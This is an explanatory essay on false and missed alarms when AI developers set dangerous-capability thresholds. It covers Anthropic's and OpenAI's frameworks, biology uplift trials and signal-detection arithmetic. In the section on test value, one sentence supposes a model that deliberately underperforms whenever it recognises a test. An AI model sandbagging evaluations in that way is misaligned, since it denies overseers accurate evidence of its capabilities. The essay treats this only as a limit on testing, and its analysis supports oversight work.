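# False alarms and missed alarms in setting dangerous capability thresholds for AI

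## What a capability threshold is and the two ways it can fail

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer has said in advance that a model will need stronger safeguards. Developers set these thresholds for abilities that could cause very large-scale harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and test new models to see whether they have reached one. The tests can lead a developer to treat a model as dangerous when it lacks the capability, which is a false alarm, or to clear a model that has it, which is a missed alarm.

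In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had to decide whether to release its new model, Claude Opus 4, under existing protections or much more expensive ones. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company focused on biology, and its test results were mixed.

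In one trial, participants in groups of eight to ten each spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, each figure give or take 13 points. The improvement, or "uplift", was 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The result was slightly below 2.8, but the groups were too small to make that difference very reliable. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures.

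Two other tests had Claude Opus 4 work through long virology tasks by itself. A score below 50% would count as ruling the danger out, and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Given five tries at each task, the model scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It also did better than human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold was 27, and the model's predecessor had done better than the experts on 18. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model over three days. They saw substantially more risk in some steps toward a weapon, but in other steps they saw errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

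According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block material relevant to weapons. Classifiers use extra computing power and inevitably block some legitimate work. The package also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic wrote that it might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model fell short of the threshold.

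OpenAI made the same choice twice that summer. It placed ChatGPT agent in its High category for biology, although the *ChatGPT agent System Card* concedes that there was no "definitive evidence" that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI used nearly the same words when it placed GPT-5 in that category.

### Safety frameworks and other kinds of limit

Anthropic's threshold comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is an example of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy that links capability thresholds to tests, safeguards and decisions. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies. More than a dozen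 developers followed after signing commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Developers use different terms for capability thresholds, and Google calls its own "Critical Capability Levels."

All of these policies share an "if-then" form. If a model reaches the capability, the developer must add safeguards it judges good enough before it trains the model further or releases it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this form for dangers that have not appeared yet, because it should keep developers from paying for safeguards too early or adding them too late. Both benefits depend on the "if" condition being met at the right time.

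A developer or regulator could base a threshold on something other than capability, most simply the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. Anyone with the training records can check that number, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But computation is a crude stand-in for danger, so a compute threshold can produce both missed alarms and false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that such a threshold can pass over small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign ones.

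A risk threshold, at the other extreme, specifies how much harm, at what probability, is too much. Aviation has used one for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are the ideal basis for decisions about AI, but that nobody can rely on them yet. The probability of an AI-assisted attack depends on how many people want to carry one out, what else they have access to and how well society has prepared, and there is no record of past disasters from which to estimate it. The paper therefore recommends that companies first decide what level of risk they will accept, then work out which capabilities would push risk past that level, and base their decisions mainly on those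 capabilities. They would use computation only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

Because a capability threshold is based on what a model can do, an alarm can be true even if nobody ever misuses the model. A year without harm after an alarm is therefore poor evidence that the alarm was false.

A red line is an outright prohibition. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. It defines them as bans on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". One example is a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to an AI system. A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold may still release it once the safeguards are in place, whereas no safeguard makes it acceptable to cross a red line. The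 distinction is less clear at extreme levels of capability, where some frameworks require a halt to development. The campaign's organisers cite OpenAI's rule of this kind as a red line already in operation.

### Four outcomes

A model either has the capability or lacks it, and the developer either sounds the alarm or does not, which gives four cases.

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks the capability |
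|---|---|---|
| **Developer declares the threshold reached, or acts as if it were** | True alarm | False alarm |
| **Developer does neither** | Missed alarm | Correct silence |

A late alarm is a missed alarm that somebody eventually corrects. Precautionary decisions belong in the top row, since the safeguards burden users and the developer however the decision is described. A false alarm about a model differs from a classifier's mistake about a single request. Blocking a student's harmless question is part of the burden of sounding an alarm, and it happens after true alarms as well as false ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which also cover cybersecurity, triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic now limits this burden by offering vetted organisations a second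 version of the same model with fewer restrictions, an arrangement that continues in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Claude Opus 4 is in the top row of the table, but its column is still uncertain. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that written plans are an imperfect proxy for what a real attacker would have to do, since they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

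A trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested something closer to the real task. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to carry out harmless procedures that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

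The evidence leans towards a false alarm in 2025 but doesn't establish one, because nine successes in total are too few to rule out a moderate effect. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, although Anthropic's figure was for an entire weapons pathway and the trial measured separate laboratory tasks.

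If the alarm was false, models soon gained the capability it warned about. By September 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons.

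### Moving the cut-off

A test's sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that it flags. Its specificity is the share of models without the capability that it clears, and its false alarm rate is the share of those same models that it flags. The base rate is the probability, before testing, that a given model has the capability. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that have the capability.

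Suppose that each model gets a single score on some test. Safe models' scores vary with ability and luck, forming a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 (about two thirds of them fall between −1 and 1). Dangerous models' scores form a curve of the same shape centred on 2. The curves overlap, and a safe model is as likely as a dangerous one to score exactly 1. The developer picks a cut-off and sounds the alarm for every model that scores above it. The last column of the table assumes that one model in five is dangerous.

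| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Positive predictive value at a base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 85% |

Each row gives an operating point, the pair of sensitivity and false alarm rate that a chosen cut-off produces on a given test. With a cut-off of 0, the developer catches nearly every dangerous model but also flags half of the safe ones. With a cut-off of 2, it flags almost none of the safe models but misses half of the dangerous ones. Moving the cut-off reduces one error only by increasing the other.

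The last column follows from counting. Take 100 models, 20 of them dangerous. With the cut-off at 1, the test flags about 17 of the 20 and about 13 of the 80 safe ones, so 17 alarms in 30 are true. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))].

If only one model in twenty were dangerous, only 22% of the alarms from the same test with the same cut-off would be correct. The best cut-off therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, as well as on how much harm each kind of error does.

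Improving the test can reduce both missed alarms and false alarms, whereas moving the cut-off reduces one only by increasing the other. Suppose that better elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do, moves the centre of the dangerous models' curve from 2 to 3 and leaves the safe models' curve unchanged. A cut-off at 1.5 then catches 93% of the dangerous models and falsely flags 7% of the safe ones, compared with 84% and 16% before. Larger trials also help to the extent that the spread in scores comes from chance, but they don't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, such as one that uses a written plan as a substitute for laboratory work.

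The two-curve picture simplifies how real thresholds work. Capability comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide where "dangerous" begins before anyone can count errors. A developer also tests only a handful of models a year and seldom learns whether any of them was in fact dangerous, so it cannot measure its sensitivity the way a hospital can by checking old scans against later diagnoses. The picture is still useful for separating two disputes that are often confused, one over how good the tests are and the other over how much evidence should set off the alarm.

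That separation is the central idea of signal detection theory, from which this analysis comes. Engineers developed the theory in the 1940s and 1950s for radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen was an aircraft. Psychologists then applied it to human perception. *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), by David Green and John Swets, gave the standard account. Two operators with equally sharp eyes can have very different records of false alarms and misses if one reports every flicker and the other waits until he is sure. The distance between the curves measures how well an operator can tell aircraft from noise, and the cut-off reflects how readily he reports one.

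Safety frameworks express the cut-off as a burden of proof. Under a rule-out standard, safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the capability is absent, which is in effect a low cut-off. A rule-in standard sets a high cut-off, since safeguards apply only once the developer has shown that the capability is present. Anthropic applied a rule-out standard to Claude Opus 4. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe bioweapon risk but had not ruled it out.

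People hold three main views on where to set the alarm. Some would trigger it as soon as a developer can no longer rule the capability out, because they expect a missed alarm to do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. Others would wait for positive evidence of the capability, because safeguards burden every user and because people who meet many false alarms respond more slowly or weakly to the next alarm (alarm fatigue). Still others would grade the warning, with stronger responses to stronger evidence, instead of relying on a single threshold.

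## How error costs and base rates determine the best setting

Much of the disagreement between these views depends on how much worse a missed alarm is than a false alarm and on the base rate. A developer that can estimate both can calculate where to set its alarm threshold.

### The cost-ratio rule

Let *q* be the probability that a model has the capability once the test results are in. Sounding the alarm is a mistake only if the model lacks the capability, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − *q*) × C<sub>FA</sub>, where C<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent is a mistake only if the model has the capability, and its expected cost is *q* × C<sub>miss</sub>. The developer should sound the alarm when silence has the higher expected cost, which happens when

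*q* > C<sub>FA</sub> ÷ (C<sub>FA</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>).

The probability at which the alarm should sound depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the alarm should sound when the model is more than 50% likely to have the dangerous capability. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%.

Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H). B is how much better off treatment leaves a sick patient, and H is how much worse off it leaves a healthy one. The two formulas are identical if C<sub>miss</sub> replaces B and C<sub>FA</sub> replaces H.

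In the medical definitions, B is only the part of the disease's harm that treatment would remove. Likewise, the cost of a missed alarm is only the harm that safeguards would have prevented, which may be much less than all the harm the model does. If the safeguards would stop only half of the attacks, that cost is half of the harm from the attacks. A developer with weak safeguards therefore has less reason to sound an early alarm, unless it has a better response, such as withholding the model.

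The rule can also be used to calculate the cost ratio that a trigger implies. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give an example from breast cancer screening. A radiologist who follows up every case with a cancer probability above 5% is in effect treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. Lowering the trigger to 2% raises the ratio to 49. In their illustration, that change raises the share of cancers found from 80% to 95%, but also raises the share of healthy women who get a false alarm from 20% to 50%.

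A test usually produces a score, not a probability, so the developer still has to work out which scores should set off the alarm. It can do this with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given score is among dangerous models than among safe ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a model is dangerous after the test are the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If *p* is the base rate, the alarm should sound for every score with

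likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × [C<sub>FA</sub> ÷ C<sub>miss</sub>].

Swets and colleagues credit this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for signal detection. In the earlier two-curve example, where safe models' scores centre on 0 and dangerous models' scores on 2, a score of *x* has a likelihood ratio of e<sup>2*x* − 2</sup>. The formula then gives these settings:

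| Base rate | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Likelihood-ratio cut-off | Best cut-off score | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Equal | 19 | 2.5 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 50 times | 0.38 | 0.5 | 93% | 30% |
| 20% | 50 times | 0.08 | −0.3 | 99% | 60% |

The test is equally good in all three rows. In the last two, the best cut-off has a likelihood ratio below 1, so the alarm should sound even for some scores that are more typical of safe models.

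Organisations often leave the cut-off alone when the base rate changes. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, complained that people in many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. In one of his examples, manufacturers chose the cut-offs for HIV blood tests when the tests screened donated blood, and left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. About 30 in 100,000 low-risk blood donors had the virus, compared with 45,000 in 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculated that, with costs held constant, the best likelihood-ratio cut-off was about 3,000 for the donors and nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

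AI developers face a similar shift as models improve and the base rate of dangerous capabilities rises. A cut-off that suited last year's models will then require too much evidence of danger before raising an alarm about this year's, even if nobody's values have changed. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about the role of values in science, conclude from signal detection theory that nobody can set a threshold from values without information about base rates.

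### What a test result is worth

Suppose that 5% of new models have the capability, and that a pass-or-fail test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models. A flagged model therefore has a 32% chance of being dangerous (45 in 140), and a cleared one has a 0.6% chance (5 in 860).

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should apply safeguards when the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. It should therefore act on a positive result, even though two in three alarms will be false, and it can accept a negative result. If each false alarm costs one unit, following the test costs 95 units for false alarms and 250 for the five misses, a total of 345. Safeguarding every model would cost 950 units, and safeguarding none would cost 2,500.

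When a danger is rare, most alarms will be false, even if the detector is very sensitive and its cut-off is very strict (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995, *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*). A high share of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that a developer has set its cut-off too low.

If the base rate rises to 20% and the test and the costs stay the same, a model that passes has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous (20 in 740). That is above the 2% trigger, so the developer should apply safeguards even to models that pass. Following the test would cost 1,080 units per 1,000 models, compared with 800 for safeguarding all of them.

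| Base rate | Chance of danger after a positive result | Chance of danger after a negative result | Best policy if a miss costs 50 times a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% | No alarm, whatever the result |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% | Follow the test |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% | Follow the test |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% | Alarm, whatever the result |

With these costs, the test can change the decision only when the base rate is between about 0.2% and 15%. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, called the lower limit the "testing" threshold, below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and the upper limit the "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. If the base rate is above the upper limit, a developer could reasonably apply safeguards before settling whether the model needs them, as Anthropic did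 with Claude Opus 4.

A second test can strengthen the evidence that a model is safe. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the cost-ratio rule to work out how strong the evidence from a pass must be before a developer can release a model. With a base rate of 20% and a cost ratio of 50, the result must be at least 12.5 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. A pass on the 90% test is only nine times as likely. Two independent passes are 81 times as likely, which lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to 0.3%.

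Independent tests are hard to get, though. Kaur counts a hundred probes as one trial if an expert adapts each probe to the model's last answer. A separate trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed. And if a model deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test, all the tests may be wrong for the same reason.

Long lists of fixed prompts are a weak test for rare behaviour. Kaur works through a case in which a model is as likely to be dangerous as not before testing, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a delay. Testers would need 915 harmless answers in a row to conclude that the model produces harmful output once in 200 prompts rather than once in 100. If the choice were between one in 20,000 and one in 10,000, they would need 92,097.

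All of these calculations require the test's error rates. A developer could measure sensitivity by running its test on a reference model that definitely has the capability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the capability in them.

### Many tests, many alarms

A developer that tests eight models a year for three capabilities each runs 24 tests. If all the models are safe, the tests are independent and each has a 10% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9<sup>24</sup>, or 92%, and the average is 2.4 a year. Outsiders who see two or three false alarms every year may decide that the tests are worthless, even though each test is working as designed.

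To cut the yearly chance of a false alarm to 10%, the developer would have to reduce each test's false alarm rate to 0.44%. In the two-curve example, this requires a cut-off of about 2.6, at which the test would catch only 27% of dangerous models.

Under the cost-ratio rule, the accumulation of false alarms is not in itself a reason to use a stricter cut-off. Two false alarms cost twice as much as one, but the rule already balances the cost of each against the miss it might have prevented. A stricter cut-off makes sense if false alarms also do damage beyond their own cost, for example because staff respond less well to the next alarm. The developer should then include that damage in C<sub>FA</sub>. Misses also accumulate. A test with 90% sensitivity has a 41% chance of missing at least one of five dangerous models.

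In practice the 24 tests would not be independent, because related models answer many of the same questions. If a test is too easy, it will probably raise a false alarm for a whole family of models. The average stays at 2.4 false alarms a year, but some years will have none and others will have a cluster.

### Early and late alarms

The calculations so far assume each model is independent of earlier ones, but a developer's next model usually keeps the abilities of the last one and adds to them. If progress continues, a false alarm today is an early alarm about a later model, so the developer has to decide when to raise the alarm.

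Let each month of unnecessary safeguards before the crossing cost C<sub>early</sub>, and each month without safeguards after it cost C<sub>late</sub>. Putting the alarm off by one more day saves a day of C<sub>early</sub> if the crossing is still to come, and adds a day of C<sub>late</sub> if it has already happened. The developer should stop waiting when the probability that the crossing has happened reaches

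C<sub>early</sub> ÷ (C<sub>early</sub> + C<sub>late</sub>).

The best alarm date is therefore a quantile of the forecast, meaning the date by which the crossing has a given probability of having happened. Gneiting (2009) sets out the general theory in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. When errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, and the harm grows in proportion to the size of the error, the best single number to plan around is a quantile, which usually differs from the average. Electricity companies face the same problem when deciding how much reserve power to hold, according to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015).

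If lateness is 20 times as harmful as earliness, the best alarm date is the 4.8% point (1 in 21) of the forecast. Suppose the developer's forecast is bell-shaped, with the crossing expected in 12 months and a standard deviation of 4 months. The 4.8% point is then 1.67 standard deviations before the expected date, a little after month 5. An alarm on that date would come too early about 95% of the time, and by nearly seven months on average. If the safeguards take three months to build, work on them has to begin around month 2 to finish by then.

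Greater uncertainty about timing is also a reason to act sooner, provided that acting too late does more harm than acting too early. With a standard deviation of 8 months instead of 4, the best date to act would already have passed.

Forecasts of AI capabilities should have wide margins of error. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median answer was after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that models had already reached that level. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, lists OpenAI's o3 among them. A developer that expected models to reach that level in five years,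 and considered lateness 20 times as harmful as earliness, would have raised the alarm immediately only if its forecast had a standard deviation of at least three years.

The assumption that costs grow in proportion to time is easier to defend for early alarms than for late ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of when to release AI models whose weights anyone can download, also assumes a fixed cost for each year of delay. But a developer that publishes a model's weights before noticing what the model can do cannot take them back, so being a week late may be almost as harmful as being a year late. Such a large one-off loss makes the best alarm date earlier still. However, a developer that keeps testing doesn't have to commit to a date today, and it may be worth waiting a few weeks for a result that would settle the question.

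### Disputed costs and missing base rates

No agreed figures exist for the cost of a false alarm or of a missed alarm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), discussing which companies should face outside audits, notes that some people would tolerate more unnecessary audits, while others would tolerate a larger number of dangerous companies escaping audit.

The importance of the dispute depends on the test result. With a 5% base rate and the 90% test, a positive result justifies an alarm for anyone who thinks a miss is at least 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm, and few people who worry about biological weapons would put the ratio lower. After a negative result, an alarm is justified only for someone who puts the ratio above 171. People with very different values can therefore agree about a clear positive and still disagree about a negative or borderline score.

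Forecasts give a rough idea of the size of C<sub>miss</sub>. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had certain capabilities. The extra 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year. One developer's safeguards could prevent only some of those deaths, and fewer if its rivals sell similar models without safeguards. A false alarm blocks questions, slows research and uses extra computing, and there is no accepted way to convert these effects into lives.

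Such estimates also change with the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that most forecasters who saw the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that this likelihood would double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

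Base rates have a different problem, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The probability of a single case depends on which group of cases it is counted in. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that an event "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result". A new AI model belongs to the classes of all frontier models, its developer's models, and models that beat experts on virology questions. The base rate might be 2% in the first class and 30% in the last. With a cost ratio of 50, the 90% test would be worth following at a base rate of 2%, but it could not change the decision at 30%.

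Counting past cases doesn't settle the base rate. If no model in the chosen class has ever proved dangerous, a frequentist may put the probability at zero, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out, while a Bayesian would start from a prior belief and arrive at a higher number. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that the reference-class problem isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities and no event has a single true one. That may be right philosophically, but the developer still has to choose a number, though not a precise one. In the example, every base rate from 0.2% to 15% leads to the same policy, so the choice of class matters only when the candidate classes give base rates on different sides of one of those limits.

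A cautious developer might use the upper end of its range of estimates, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* mentions as a way to err on the safe side. But if the developer has also chosen a high cost ratio out of caution, it is counting the same concern twice.

The rule is hardest to use when the possible loss is enormous. If someone considers a miss a million times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger is a probability of about one in a million. Starting from a 5% base rate, the developer would need five independent passes on the 90% test to get below that trigger. Yet the chance that all five tests share some flaw is surely greater than one in a million. In practice, the alarm would sound whatever the test results were, so testing would be pointless.

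People also dispute the probabilities at this scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01%, while the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates imply about 10% by 2100, at least a thousand times as much. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people disagree about the structure of the catastrophic scenarios as well as the numbers. The result of an expected-cost calculation therefore depends mostly on whose opinions are used as inputs.

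Some people also reject counting losses in proportion to their size. The Dutch limits on nuclear accidents, which Koessler and colleagues cite, become a hundred times stricter when deaths rise tenfold, whereas a rule that counted only expected deaths would make them ten times stricter. In medicine, Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the thresholds doctors use often differ from those the formula gives, and that researchers have built other versions of the formula around regret. A developer can include an aversion to disaster in the cost-ratio rule by raising C<sub>miss</sub>, but the formula doesn't determine how much to raise it.

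### Estimating risk directly

Estimating C<sub>miss</sub> requires estimating how likely a capability is to lead to harm. Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive capability thresholds from limits on acceptable risk, with each limit covering a particular harm over a particular period. To estimate the likelihood of that harm, they suggest mapping how a model's capabilities could lead to it, starting with a few important scenarios.

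They argue that companies mostly ask whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, and give too little weight to how likely that harm is. This can make thresholds too restrictive, since would-be attackers may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. Even an alarm that correctly detects the capability then brings little benefit.

A company or regulator choosing the limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how many false negatives to accept for each false positive. Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that grows with the severity and irreversibility of the harm. Other industries offer little guidance on the actual number, because the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending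 on the industry and the country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want them to "inform", but not "determine", decisions. A company whose estimate is above the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but would not automatically have to stop a release. They also warn that a company could produce an artificially low estimate to stay under the limit. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about separate steps towards a biological weapon, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

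Two years later, developers still mostly expressed acceptable risk through capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), whereas other safety-critical industries combine severity with likelihood. The paper also found that developers use inconsistent baselines to measure how much risk a model adds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes estimating risk with networks of linked probabilities, warns against using earlier AI systems as the baseline. If each model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the one before, small increases could add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

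## How published safety frameworks set their alarms

None of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind includes a target sensitivity or false alarm rate. Each company still implicitly chooses a balance between false alarms and missed alarms when it decides how much proof to require, how large a safety buffer to keep, how often and how hard to test, who makes the decision, and what happens after an alarm.

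OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to naming a target. It commits the company to tests with "high precision and high recall", which mean high positive predictive value and high sensitivity. The framework gives no figure for either, and achieving both is difficult when dangerous models are rare. Suppose "high" means 90% for both and one model in twenty has the capability. The test's false alarm rate can then be at most about 0.5%. In the earlier two-curve example, the centres of the curves would have to be 3.8 standard deviations apart instead of 2.

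### The wording of the thresholds

A developer can get fewer alarms from the same tests by defining the dangerous capability more narrowly. Anthropic has rewritten both of its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction since it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force at that release, set the first threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and keeps the phrase "significantly help", but covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to build and deploy a radiological weapon would therefore have reached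 the old threshold but not the new one.

Neither version quantifies "significantly". The uplift limits that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 were specific to one trial, and the company could change them without amending its policy. On a strict reading, "create/obtain and deploy" requires a model to help with the whole process from acquiring a weapon to deploying it, but the participants in that trial wrote plans only for acquiring one.

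The second threshold changed more. In 2025 it covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, for example by designing new weapons, speeding up existing processes or lowering technical barriers. Since a revision in May 2026, a model reaches the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic spells out what that means:

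- The people using the model are a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes.
- With the model, they could complete the work "end-to-end", from designing the agent to deploying it.
- Without it, they would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people.
- "Without it" means with access to nothing better than the best AI models of 2023.
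- The weapon could cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

Substitution is a harder standard than uplift. A model that doubled a specialist's speed might count as substantial uplift, but the team would still need the specialist. A model that could design an agent but not help to disperse it would also fall short of substitution. However, the change in who receives the help makes the threshold easier to reach, because a state programme already employs experts and is harder to improve than a team without any. The new threshold may therefore not be stricter for every model.

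OpenAI has a similar pair of levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat with no human involvement once connected to laboratory equipment.

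Fixing the comparison at 2021 or 2023 avoids the creeping baseline described earlier, in which each model has to be only slightly more dangerous than the last. But it makes the thresholds harder to test, because the control group in any new trial will search today's internet. Anthropic's first threshold has no stated baseline.

### The standard of proof

Anthropic's 2025 policy was a rule-out standard. To keep a model under existing safeguards, the company had to show that the model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. This took four steps:

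1. Identify the most likely and most damaging ways in which people could misuse the model.
2. Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
3. Show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from a version without safety training.
4. Forecast whether further training or better elicitation would change the results before the next full round of tests.

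If Anthropic couldn't show all this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a "substantial period" in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

Claude Opus 4's score on one of the long virology tasks fell between the rule-out and rule-in marks. The score would not have triggered an alarm under a rule-in standard, but it counted towards one under Anthropic's standard, and the company activated the stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic could still clear a model under the same standard. It ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, and the need for the next level of protection for Claude Opus 4.

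Under a rule-out standard, someone still has to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and that decision sets the operating point. Anthropic asked whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for probabilities up to 33%. By the cost-ratio rule, sounding the alarm at 33% treats a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm. A stricter reading of "unlikely" would imply a higher ratio.

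OpenAI's framework has no such default for unclear cases. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, using "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. That wording could support either standard of proof. OpenAI chose the cautious reading for ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

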